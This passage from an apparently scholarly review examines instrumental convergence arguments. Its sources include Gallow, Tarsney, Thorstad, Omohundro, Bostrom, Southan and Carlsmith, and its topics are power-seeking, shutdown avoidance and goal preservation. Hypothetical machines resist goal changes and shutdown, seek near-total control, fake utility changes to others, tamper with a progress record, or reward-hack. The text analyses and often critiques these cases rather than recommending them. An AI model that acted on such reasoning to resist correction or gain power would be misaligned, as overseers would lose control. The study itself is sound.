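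This is compatible with the three-to-one odds of going right at the fork. A random goal is equally likely to favour either of any two plans, but three of the four plans start by going right.

Gallow doesn't apply Proposition 3 to amounts of a final good, but it covers them. Suppose the possible worlds are ones in which an agent ends up with 0, 1 or 2 paperclips, which it may like or dislike for their own sake. By Proposition 3, a random agent is as likely to prefer none to one as to prefer one to none. It is also as likely to prefer a coin toss for none or two as to prefer one for certain. Preferring the certain paperclip here means valuing the second paperclip less than the first, so rising marginal value is as likely as falling marginal value. An observer who doesn't know an agent's goals therefore has no reason to expect it to prefer more of a final good to less, or to value each extra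 unit less than the last, as economists have long assumed.

Fewer agents always prefer more if the utilities of the amounts are drawn independently from the same distribution. All six orders of three amounts are then equally likely, so only one agent in six prefers two paperclips to one and one to none. For amounts from 0 to 10, only about one agent in 40 million always prefers more. A number that small should make us suspicious of the model. It treats the value of nine paperclips as unrelated to the value of ten, which few people would accept about any agent they had met.

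None of this affects the option-set proof, which concerns paperclips as means.

#### Three or more acts

Two acts can have even odds against each other without having the same chance of being best overall. To study this, Gallow adds the assumption that the utilities are independent draws from one normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. An act that is certain to bring about a particular world has an expected utility equal to a single draw. An act that might bring about any of a hundred worlds has an expected utility that averages a hundred draws, and such an average seldom strays far from μ. The certain act is therefore more likely to come out on top. (It is also more likely to come last.)

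Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by

‖P‖ = √(Σ P(world | act)²)

which is 1 for an act with a certain result and 1/2 for an act that spreads its probability evenly over four worlds. His Proposition 4 is that, in a grand-world decision, an act's chance of being best rises with this number. Suppose an agent has one act with a certain result and two others that each spread their probability evenly over four worlds of their own. The certain act is best for about 40 per cent of random goals, and each of the others for about 30 per cent.

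By his Proposition 5, each act in a grand-world decision between *n* acts has a chance of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. This minimum comes from the case of an act so uncertain that its expected utility is almost exactly μ. The agent chooses that act only if every other act's expected utility falls below μ, and each of the *n* − 1 others does so half the time. Proposition 3 implies that no act has a better than even chance of being chosen, because an act has only an even chance of being preferred to any one alternative. An observer of one-off decisions can therefore say which acts are somewhat more likely, but can't be confident that an agent with random goals will choose any particular one.

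The tilt towards choices that leave less to chance doesn't clearly favour the means on Bostrom's list either. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance. An agent that makes itself more intelligent would seem to leave more to chance, because it can't foresee what it will choose once it is more intelligent. If the agent is new and disruptive, its survival may also make the future less predictable. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If you ask someone for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still unlikely to say 500,000,000.

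### Agents that can choose again later

Gallow finds another bias when an agent makes a sequence of decisions. In his game Take or Wait, the agent can each day take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize the next day. Suppose there are ten prizes, the agent knows in advance what they are, and it must take the last if it has refused the others. Each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, so it takes the first with probability 1/10 and waits with probability 9/10.

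The result doesn't depend on how the agent plans. A resolute agent chooses among whole plans, and nine of the ten plans begin by waiting. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them, so it compares today's prize with the best of the other nine. In many simple decisions, an agent with randomly drawn goals is likely to preserve its present desires because it is again comparing one option with the best of several.

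A bias towards further choices can lead an agent to risk death even when it could stay alive safely. In another of Gallow's cases, an agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same decision again. If it can play at most twice, the game can end in five ways: the agent stops at once, dies in the first round, stops after one round, dies in the second, or survives both. If its utilities for these endings are independent draws from one normal distribution, the probability that it plays is about 64 per cent. If it could play only once, the probability would be 50 per cent.

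The case is rather contrived, because it treats death as one more ending that the agent is as likely to welcome as to dread, and it makes the safe option close off every later choice. Outside such games, an agent usually has to stay alive to have any later choices. Still, the observer has to check which option leaves more choices in each decision, and Gallow thinks it is easy to guess wrong. For example, he says an agent might have fewer choices in a world without people, not more, because other agents tend to force decisions on it.

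### Three grades of convergence

Tarsney compares the positions an agent could move into, where each position comes with a set of lotteries that the agent could bring about from there. A ranking of positions can be convergent to one of three degrees:

- Weakly convergent: a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower.
- Strictly convergent: it is more likely to choose the higher position.
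- Absolutely convergent: it chooses the higher position with probability 1.

In each case, this must hold for every distribution of goals that meets his three conditions. He then tests four ways of ranking positions by power, with a separate proposition for each.

| Power relation | What the stronger position offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery in the weaker position, and at least one more | Proposition 1: strictly convergent, but not absolutely |
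| Interiority | Every lottery in the weaker position, with room to improve on each in every direction | Proposition 2: absolutely convergent |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the weaker position's lotteries, and at least one more | Proposition 3: weakly convergent only |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy, with room to improve on each lottery in every direction | Proposition 4: strictly convergent, but not absolutely |

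Suppose an agent can press one of three buttons, labelled "models", "primes" and "film". With its old equipment, the outcome named on the button it presses happens with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.2. New equipment changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1. Every agent gains from the change unless it is indifferent between all three outcomes, so this is a case of interiority, and any agent that gains would accept a small enough risk to get the new equipment. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may work like this, though he admits that supposing they help with every goal takes quite a bit of idealisation.

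If the new equipment improved only the film button, this would be a case of inclusion. Agents that liked the film well enough would want the equipment, and the rest would be indifferent. Tarsney assumes that indifferent agents choose at random, so an agent with randomly drawn goals takes the equipment more than half the time but not always.

Neither relation ranks the two branches of the fork, because the left branch's only ending, A, isn't among the endings on the right. Tarsney's permuted relations avoid this problem by counting relabelled copies, as Turner and colleagues do. If we relabel A as B, it matches an ending on the right.

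Permuted inclusion guarantees only that the more powerful position has at least even odds of being chosen, and in an example of Tarsney's the odds are exactly even. Going up leads to the models with probability 3/6, the primes with 2/6 and the film with 1/6. Going down leads to a choice between two lotteries. The first gives the models a probability of 2/6, the primes 3/6 and the film 1/6, and the second gives the models 1/6, the primes 4/6 and the film 1/6. Swapping the models and the primes turns the upper path into the first lottery, so the lower path counts as more powerful. But an agent goes up if it prefers the models to the primes and down if it prefers the primes, and a random agent is equally likely to have either preference.

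### Survival

A dead agent can only do nothing, which leads to a single lottery over outcomes. Tarsney supposes that the agent could instead stay alive and do nothing, with the same results. The lotteries available to the living agent then include the dead agent's, so no agent loses by surviving. Usually the living agent could also shift that lottery's probabilities in any direction, in which case every agent that has any preference between outcomes strictly prefers to survive. One exception would be a death that ruled out some outcome completely, because the living agent could not make that outcome any less likely.

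The argument depends heavily on this supposition, which doesn't hold for every agent. A man whose life insurance would pay for his daughter's operation can't get the same result just by staying alive. The same goes for a machine whose goal is to save its owners money, if they have to pay for electricity whenever it is on. For these agents, death makes possible something that survival doesn't, and neither set of lotteries includes the other. This is also true of an agent that cares about its own existence, such as one whose only goal is to be off.

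Turner and colleagues' argument about shutdown doesn't depend on the supposition, because it compares the number of endings on each side and not the endings themselves. It depends instead on the relabelling argument, and it supports a weaker conclusion, that most reward functions favour staying on. Tarsney's argument, where its premise holds, implies that no agent will give up anything to be destroyed. Neither argument shows how much an agent would give up to survive.

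Neither argument applies to Gallow's roulette game. Stopping at once guarantees a particular outcome and playing does not, so none of Tarsney's four relations ranks the two choices.

### Why no scale of power fits every agent

Tarsney shows in his Proposition 5 that no complete ranking of the positions an agent could be in is even weakly convergent. This applies, for example, to a ranking that scores each position by finding the highest probability the agent could give each possible event and averaging the results.

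His proof uses easy-to-please agents, which think nearly every outcome is excellent and a few are terrible, and hard-to-please agents, which think nearly every outcome is worthless and a few are excellent. Suppose there are four outcomes. From one position, the agent can veto any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. From the other, it can promote any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest with 1/6 each. The table gives the expected utility of each position for an agent that assigns 0 to one outcome and 1 to the others, and for an agent that assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the others.

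| | Easy to please (1, 1, 1, 0) | Hard to please (1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Veto one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Promote one outcome | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, so it prefers the veto. The hard-to-please agent prefers to promote. A distribution made up almost entirely of either kind can meet all three of Tarsney's conditions, since they require only that the observer not know which outcome is the exception. Whichever option a ranking puts higher, it makes the wrong prediction for a population that mostly prefers the other. To do better, the observer needs to know something about how agents of this sort get their goals.

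#### Near-absolute power

An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome for certain. Its options include every possible lottery, and so every option available from any other position. The two kinds of agent therefore agree here that absolute power is at least as good as any other position.

Hard-to-please and easy-to-please agents would still differ over how much they would risk for absolute power. Suppose that an attempt to gain it either succeeds or leads to the worst outcome. A hard-to-please agent that can already promote an outcome has an expected utility of 1/2, so it will make the attempt if the chance of failure is below 1/2. An easy-to-please agent in the same position has an expected utility of 5/6, so it will accept a chance of failure of up to 1/6. An easy-to-please agent that already has the veto has everything it wants and will accept no risk.

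Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but Tarsney points out that nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly as the set of lotteries grows. So instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of getting close to total control, and much less informative in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people control very little of what happens and seeking power means giving up other things, such as a quiet life.

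An agent can gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking any from others. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping that anyone suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Once they want different toppings and stop giving way, one person's power limits another's, and an agent that seeks power will to some extent take it from others.

### Counting sheep

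Thorstad objects to counting endings. He imagines designers replacing the single switched-off state with a large network of states where the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within this network, which he calls Dreamland, but can never leave. If we add 96 Dreamland states to the four endings at the fork, independent draws give the agent a 96 per cent chance of going to Dreamland.

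Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If they accept the result, they must also accept that there is an easy way to deal with agents that resist shutdown, by offering them Dreamland. Or they can reply that one way of counting sheep is much like another, so an intelligent agent would value all the states in Dreamland about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply. But if it is right, we can't predict behaviour by counting states, which is the method the original argument about shutdown used.

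The reply also violates Gallow's independence condition, under which learning the utility of one world gives no information about the utility of another. If B, C and D are copies of the same film with slightly different colours, an agent that likes one probably likes them all. When their values match perfectly, the agent goes right with probability 1/2 instead of 3/4. If the rewards are normally distributed and the three films' values have a correlation of 0.8, the probability is about 0.61.

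Proposition 4 has a more serious problem, because its tilt towards certainty depends on dividing up the worlds in a way that matches what the agent cares about. Suppose an act's result is certain, but is described so finely that it becomes a million equally likely worlds, which differ only in where the dust settles on the disk. Gallow's measure of certainty falls from 1 to 1/1,000, although nothing has changed that most agents would care about. If the agent values all million worlds alike, averaging over them doesn't bring its expected utility any closer to μ, so the act is as likely to be best as it was before. Proposition 3 is less vulnerable, because the mirror argument needs only that every goal be as likely as its mirror image, and that can be true when similar worlds have similar values.

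Some of Tarsney's results also hold when agents tend to value similar outcomes similarly. Rearranging utilities can then turn a probable goal into an improbable one, which violates his symmetry condition. Propositions 3 and 4 rely on that condition because they count relabelled copies. Propositions 1 and 2 don't need it, because they compare a position with another that offers the same lotteries and more.

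A defender of the argument about shutdown could count kinds of ending instead of individual endings. An agent that stays on can fill disks with films, models or primes, which are very different from one another, while Dreamland is a single kind of thing. That seems the right response, but sorting endings into kinds requires some knowledge of what the agent cares about. The difference between 1,000 and 1,001 grains of sand barely matters to a machine that wants as many as possible, but it decides whether a machine that wants exactly 1,000 has succeeded.

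### How lucky is an agent to have its goals?

Thorstad's most general objection is that rearrangements of an agent's goal don't affect what the agent does. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 3 to being shut down and no more than 2 to anything else. It acts on those values and shuts itself down, even though most rearrangements of them would make some other state the best. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have had one of them as its goal.

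He gives the example of meeting an old lady at a crossing. He assigns a value of 1 to helping her and −100 to robbing her, but the opposite assignment is also possible. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements of the values favour a crime. His upbringing wasn't a random draw from these rearrangements, so this doesn't mean that he only narrowly avoided becoming a criminal. The same might be true of an agent that learned its values reasonably well from reasonably good examples.

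Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power "in the absence of prior information", but acknowledge that designers have such information, since they usually try to specify a good reward. They add that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't favour harmful power-seeking, but the count of rearrangements doesn't establish that claim about design.

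People who fear a machine takeover have to argue that machines will try to disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks that even if an agent did resist being switched off, this wouldn't show that it would want to disempower anyone, unless it saw disempowering everyone as the only way to stay on. Shutdown avoidance does help answer the objection that we could always turn such a machine off. Turner and colleagues go further and conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they measure power by how well an agent can achieve its goals, and an agent might seek more power in this sense in order to save whales.

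The argument for catastrophe also depends on how much power agents pursue, since they must seek so much that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes and hopes to receive his salary each month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. None of the theorems about random goals implies that agents in general would pursue power that far. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power comes closest, since it implies that agents have a reason to seek nearly total control if they can get it without sacrificing too much else they value. The size of that sacrifice depends on their other values, and it would be large for an agent that hates what it would have to do to gain control, such as robbing banks.

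Writers who worry about catastrophe can argue from how designers actually produce an agent's goals instead of assuming that the goals are random. Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong, and cites an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. He doubts that such errors would grow into the disregard for human interests that the argument for catastrophe requires, partly because language models understand instructions better than these simple systems did. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model could recognise a bad plan when somebody described it, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do during a long task when nobody had pointed out which of its plans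 were bad.

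## Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Omohundro and Bostrom argue that a machine with almost any goal, good or bad, would usually have a reason to stop people from changing that goal. If they are right, it would be harder to correct a machine that had learned a bad goal by giving it a better one.

### The argument from later acts

Suppose a machine cares only about how many paperclips it makes, and can make 100 a day for ten days. At the end of the first day, a technician offers to replace its goal with that of making thumbtacks. The argument has four steps:

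1. The goal that the machine has tomorrow will determine what it makes tomorrow.
2. With the new goal it would make thumbtacks, so it would finish with 100 paperclips instead of 1,000.
3. The machine hasn't changed yet, so it compares these futures by its present goal, which ranks 1,000 paperclips above 100.
4. It therefore has a reason to refuse the offer, and to stop the technician from changing the goal without its consent.

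*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains the third step. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) A machine choosing between two goals needs a standard for comparing them, and the only one it has is the goal it already holds.

Nothing here depends on paperclips. Let S be the set of things an agent could do after the change. Let *a* be the member of S that its present utility function U ranks highest, and let *b* be the member that the new goal would lead it to choose. Since *b* can't rank above the best member of S,

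U(*a*) ≥ U(*b*)

This argument is similar to the proof that extra options never hurt. It likewise assumes that the agent will choose well if it keeps its goal, and that changing the goal affects only which member of S the agent picks.

Like the argument that a chess robot will resist being switched off, this one assumes that the agent now cares about what happens afterwards. If our machine cared only about the paperclips it made on the first day, it wouldn't care what its goal was on the second, and would accept the technician's offer in return for one extra paperclip before midnight. Since it counts the paperclips from all ten days, it would want more than 900 extra.

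Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals. A machine built to make paperclips will give up the subgoal of buying steel wire if it finds that copper wire is cheaper. He also thinks that for software, keeping the goal may matter more than surviving. A paperclip program could let someone delete it if a copy with the same goal kept running, but it would lose almost everything it valued if it survived and its goal changed to making thumbtacks.

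### Two buttons

Gallow describes a case in which an agent must change its goal to achieve it. The agent repeatedly has to press one of two buttons, and its only goal is to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing the left button changes this goal to pressing the right one as many times as possible. Pressing the right button makes the agent want to press the left one.

Suppose the agent has three presses and can predict its own later choices. If it starts on the left, it will then want to press the right button as often as it can. But pressing right would make it want to press left, so only one of the remaining two presses will be on the right, and the agent ends up with two left presses in total. If it starts on the right, it keeps its goal but has used up a press, and by the same reasoning it gets only one left press. The inequality doesn't apply, because the act that changes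 the agent's goal is also the act that the goal requires.

### How often would random desires favour keeping them?

Gallow asks what an agent with randomly drawn desires would do, because one strange goal can't show that agents in general are indifferent to losing their goals. He imagines an agent that can keep or change its desires before choosing between two prizes, *a* and *b*. If it changes its desires, it will prefer *a*.

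Suppose first that the agent cares only about which prize it gets. If it already prefers *a*, it gets *a* either way and is indifferent to the change. If it prefers *b*, it wants to keep its desires. Each preference is equally likely, so half of all random agents strictly prefer to keep their desires and none strictly prefers to change them.

Gallow then lets the agent care about the change itself, which gives four possible worlds:

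| | Gets *a* | Gets *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its desires | Possible | Possible |
| Changes its desires | Certain if it changes | Never happens |

An agent that keeps its desires can later choose between two prizes, and so can reach the better of two worlds, while an agent that changes its desires can reach only one other world. Gallow concludes that the agent is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its desires. If the utilities of the three worlds are independent draws from one distribution, each world is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the probability is 2/3. With ten prizes instead of two, it would be 10/11. With no later choice of prize, it would be 1/2.

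Similar outcomes are less of a problem for this result than for the argument that counts ways of staying switched on. An agent that likes *a* will probably value getting it about as much whether or not its desires change. As the values of getting *a* with and without that change move closer, the probability that the agent keeps its desires rises from 2/3 towards 3/4. The probability falls towards 1/2 only if the agent cares far more about whether its desires change than about which prize it gets.

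Gallow calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. He claims only that in a great many decisions an agent is more likely to preserve its desires than to change them, because he has no natural way of assigning probabilities to the decisions an agent might face. He adds that an agent that keeps its desires may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change them. But he says it wouldn't necessarily want to get rid of people, because they might also help it satisfy its desires.

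### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent makes no instrumental mistake by dropping its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, their name for instrumental rationality, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom rely on means-rationality, which an agent violates by failing to take a required means to a goal it has. They argue that an agent that drops its goal does not fail in this way at any time, because it can do everything else the goal requires before dropping it, and afterwards it no longer has the goal.

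In an online discussion of the paper, Southan agrees that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually rational. He denies only that abandoning a goal is irrational.

A critic in the discussion simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no interest in the wall. She stops painting only once she no longer has a goal that requires it.

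The critic replies that Marian made her mistake when she decided not to press the button. At that moment she still wanted a blue wall, and she knew she wouldn't get one unless she kept wanting it. Keeping the goal was therefore a necessary means to achieving it, and she failed to take that means.

Southan and his co-authors call this the delay objection. They accept that an agent is normally irrational if it ensures that it will later lack the means it needs, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because by the time the agent fails, it no longer has that goal. The critic answers that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the means to its end, whether or not the end is reached. That seems right. If a lorry demolished the wall on the second morning, Marian would fail without having been irrational, and if she threw away her brushes on the first evening, she would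 be irrational even if a neighbour happened to finish the job.

The exception is also hard to limit. Suppose Marian poisons herself on the first evening instead of leaving the button alone. She would have no goals once dead, so she would never fail to achieve a goal she had at the time. Anyone who thinks poisoning herself was a poor way to get the wall painted should say the same about not pressing the button.

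### Whose standard applies on Tuesday?

Another character in the paper, Ronya, has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. One commenter judges her by the goal she had on Monday, and counts one failure if she drops it and none if she keeps it. Southan counts no failures in either case, because if she drops the goal, she no longer has it when she declines the cake.

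The two counts correspond to two ways of valuing the future, which another commenter writes as formulas. Let sₜ be the state of the world at time t, let V₀ measure value by the agent's present goal, and let Vₜ measure it by whatever goal the agent has at time t. An agent might maximise either of these:

E[Σ V₀(sₜ)]

E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)]

Here E means the expected value and Σ adds up the values over time. An agent that maximises the first quantity uses a fixed standard, so it has the reason Omohundro and Bostrom describe for keeping its goal. An agent that maximises the second has a reason to switch at once to a goal that is very easy to achieve. Our paperclip machine, for instance, might switch to the goal that the sun rises.

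Miller and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a machine tampers with its internal record of progress to raise the number on it. They say the machine's goal was always to have a high number on the record, and its designers had misunderstood this. On this description, the machine hasn't changed its final goal.

Southan says his argument doesn't depend on the second formula, because abandoning a goal needn't satisfy the agent in any way. He suggests that an agent could judge the future by its current goal and still treat a failure as irrelevant if it will no longer have the goal when the failure happens.

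People do have goals like this. A man learning the banjo may want to play well for as long as he enjoys it, and not care whether he gives it up after that. But this condition is part of what he wants, so his goal differs from that of a man who wants to play well in ten years' time however he feels about it by then. It is also hard to state the condition so that the agent is indifferent to losing its goal. Suppose Ronya minds refusing cake only while she has her goal, and there is one chance in ten that she will be too full to eat tomorrow's slice. Keeping the goal then brings 0.1 expected failures and dropping it brings none, so she has a reason to drop it. One commenter says people have tried to describe agents that are indifferent to changes in their goals, but have not yet found a satisfying way to do it.

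The timing problem fails against an agent that uses the fixed standard. The agent still has the goal when it drops it or lets it be dropped, and judged by that goal, dropping it is worse than keeping it. But the paper is right that the standard needs defending, because an agent can want something now without wanting it to happen after the agent has stopped caring about it. Southan finds it plausible that some machines will judge the whole future by their present values, but he objects to assuming this about every rational agent.

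### When other agents reward a change

Even an agent that uses the fixed standard may choose to change its goal. Miller and colleagues describe a game in which a machine wants Alice's help and promises her a reward for it. Suppose her help would gain the machine 100 paperclips and giving the reward would lose it 20. Once she has helped, the machine has nothing to gain by rewarding her. She foresees this and doesn't help, so the machine gets nothing. If the machine visibly changed its utility function so that breaking a promise counted as badly as losing 30 paperclips, Alice could see that it would reward her, and she would help. The machine would then end up 80 paperclips ahead by its original standard.

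Changing its utility function can serve the machine's original goals better than keeping the old function and acting as if it had the new one. Miller and colleagues give the example of a villain with a brain scanner who threatens to shoot his victim, and destroy everything the victim values, unless the victim's utility function changes. The scanner would detect a pretence, so the victim's best act under the old function is to replace it. As with Schelling's house buyer, who gained by binding herself, the change affects what other people do.

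They conclude that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to produce better results as judged by its current one. They think this will usually require that the agent cares how others will treat it and that those others can at least partly observe its utility function. A machine far more powerful than everyone else would have little to gain by changing. A weaker machine would gain most by faking a change, so the others would look for evidence that is hard to fake.

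In another of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet hostile agents, so it publicly makes itself hate green paperclips. The hostile agents then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of maximising paperclips.

A series of such changes can turn an agent against its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each adopting the goal of making both. They then meet a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. They agree because they expect peace to yield enough thumbtacks to make up for having no paperclips. Both changes were rational by the goals the machines held at the time, yet the former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by building in a rule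 against any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal, but its ally might then have trusted it less.

Miller and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, in which every combination of goal and intelligence is possible in every environment. They do not challenge the weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment.

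### When it pays to resist

An agent that judges the future by its present goal has reason to prevent a change of goal when

loss from different later acts > other gains from the change + cost of preventing it

If the technician changed our paperclip machine's goal, the machine's later actions would produce 900 fewer paperclips. If blocking the technician meant making 20 fewer paperclips, the machine would still do it, unless the change led to at least 880 extra paperclips in other ways.

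Even an agent that cares about the distant future can lose nothing by changing its goal, because two goals may lead to the same acts. A commenter in the online discussion gives the example of a machine that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone. It can safely drop the condition against killing as long as no available act would make more paperclips by killing people.

Some gains from changing a goal don't depend on other agents. One is saved storage, which Bostrom lists among his exceptions. Suppose our machine has a rule about what to do with platinum, which would gain it 10,000 paperclips if it found any. If the chance of that is one in a million, the rule is worth a hundredth of a paperclip, and the machine should delete it if the resources used to store it could make more than that. An agent may also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming someone motivated by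 compassion. Bostrom mentions people who don't particularly like children but decide to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. They may want to become people who care in that way, or they may want the experience of being a parent and accept the new goal as part of it.

The agent must also be able to predict what the new goal would lead it to do. If the paperclip machine mistook the technician's visit for routine maintenance, it would have no reason to resist, even though it was about to lose 900 paperclips.

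## When a learned agent's goal cannot be separated from its mechanism

The paperclip machine refused to switch to thumbtacks because it compared two futures by its present goal. The arguments about extra computing time, weather forecasts and survival also assumed an agent that compares outcomes and acts on the comparison. Many learned agents seem to do something simpler. Similarly, a driver who has just moved house may turn into her old street after work, although she knows where she lives now. We can't predict which turn she will take just by proving which one best serves her goal.

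### Two robots in one maze

Suppose two robots take turns in the same small maze. Each starts at a junction, with cheese three steps to the left and grapes three steps to the right. It has to bring food back to the junction one piece at a time, and its battery lasts 12 steps, enough for two trips. In training, a piece of cheese earned 10 points and a grape earned 4, and both robots now fetch cheese every time.

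The first robot is a planner. It has a map of the maze, a list of what each food is worth, and a search procedure that works out where each route leads and picks the route with the highest total food value. Its goal is separable, because we could rewrite the list without changing the map or the search procedure.

The second robot has a cached policy. It stores a score for each turn at the junction, 10 for left and 4 for right, and takes the turn with the higher score. After each trip it moves that score halfway towards the points it has just earned. It keeps no record of what lies at the end of either arm.

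Suppose the cheese goes mouldy and becomes worthless. We can correct the planner's list, and the planner will turn right on its next trip without having fetched a mouldy piece. The second robot has no list to correct. It goes left, earns nothing, and lowers the score for left from 10 to 5. Since 5 is still more than 4, it goes left again, and the score falls to 2.5. Its battery is then flat, so it doesn't fetch its first grape until the next run. We could have rewritten its two scores by hand, but a large maze would need a score for every turn in every square, and we would have to do the planning ourselves to find the right scores.

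Next, we leave a spare battery one step north of the junction, where neither robot has seen one before. The battery powers another 12 steps and takes 2 to fetch, so a robot that collects it can make three trips instead of two. If the planner's map records what batteries do, the planner predicts that it can get three grapes with the battery, and collects it. It would do the same if its goal were cheese. The second robot has no score for turning north, so it ignores the battery. A neural network in the second robot's place might behave differently, because networks respond to unfamiliar scenes according to how closely they resemble familiar ones. For example, a network might approach a yellow battery as if it were cheese.

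Suppose that, for every goal concerned only with the food brought back, the best choice has some property P, such as taking a spare battery whenever it allows a trip worth making. If the planner's map is accurate and its search is thorough, it makes the best choice for its goal, so its choices have P even in mazes it has never seen. The second robot repeats what earned points in training. Its choices have P where training rewarded choices with P, and perhaps in situations that look similar, but elsewhere they have P only by luck.

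Even if the second robot has a goal, in the sense that any behaviour maximises some utility function, the proof doesn't cover that goal. It would be something like always taking the turn with the higher score, which isn't a goal about food.

Training could have taught the second robot to collect batteries. It would then keep collecting them in a maze with mains power, where the planner would stop. An observer who had seen only the training runs couldn't tell which robot was which.

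### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists face the same difficulty with a rat that presses a lever for food, since either kind of agent would press. They usually test for the difference with outcome devaluation, in which they make the food less attractive and see whether the rat presses less.

In experiments published in 1981, the psychologists Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then put some of the rats off the lever pellets by following them with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. They put the other rats off the free pellets in the same way. Finally, they let all the rats press the lever again, but supplied no pellets. The rats that had been put off the lever pellets pressed less than the others.

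If the pellets hadn't been withheld, a rat with a cached response could have learned from their nasty taste that pressing was no longer worthwhile, as our second robot learned from two wasted trips. The free pellets ensured that both groups had been ill, so illness alone couldn't explain the difference. The rats seem to have combined two facts they had learned separately, that pressing the lever produced these pellets and that these pellets were now unpleasant. A cached response to the lever doesn't include what pressing produces.

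Practice can change the result. In Adams's 1982 study, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. One animal can therefore behave like the planner early in training and like the second robot later. The test also covers only one response at a time, so a rat that passes it at the lever might fail it with another response.

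*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) cites a related argument by Heyes and Dickinson that only strict laboratory conditions can test whether an animal acts on an intention. On this view, seeing an animal approach food isn't enough to show that it intends to get the food.

### What a replaceable goal costs

Although the planner copes much better with change, there is a reason to build the other robot: planning takes much more computation. The number of plans to compare multiplies with every further move. A clever search can skip most of them, but a cached policy only has to look up one response, because training has done the work of planning in advance and stored the answers.

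A planner that is ready for any goal also needs information that its present goal doesn't require. Our first robot can switch to collecting pebbles only if its map shows where the pebbles are. A network that learns only from rewards for cheese doesn't need to represent pebbles, and if it never learned where they were, giving it a new goal won't provide that information.

Specialising therefore suits an agent with one job or a few similar ones. Separability is a matter of degree, and it depends on how varied an agent's work is and how much computation the agent can use. Very capable agents may still have separable goals, because varied work pushes designers towards planning. But we can't infer from an agent's skill alone that it has a part we could call its goal.

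### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether advanced AIs might behave well in training to gain power later, distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. Carlsmith says discussions of AI risk tend to picture a "goal slot" attached to a goal-pursuing engine, which consists of a model of the world, a capacity for means-ends reasoning and other skills. He calls an agent's goal-directedness clean if it divides up in this way. It is messy if it comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires triggered by particular situations, so that it is hard to say which parts are final goals, subgoals, beliefs or skills.

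Carlsmith places humans somewhere between agents whose goals can be separated from their mechanism and agents whose goals cannot. A person given an unfamiliar task can often work out how to do it and make a decent first attempt. Yet the same person may not want a biscuit until she walks past the jar, and may take one before she notices. Much expertise also relies on rules of thumb. A bond trader who has absorbed the right ones will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, but they might fail her if she moved to cryptocurrency. Carlsmith expects AI systems to face the same pressures, with varied work favouring explicit reasoning and fast work in a narrow field favouring habits.

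Messiness affects how well an agent can pursue something only as a means. Carlsmith imagines two equally strong and intelligent applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities. Fred enjoys the work. If both men had clean goals, Bob could do the job as well as Fred, since he would apply the same skills for a different reason. In practice Bob would probably be worse at it, because he would hesitate to push animals into cages and his distress would distract him.

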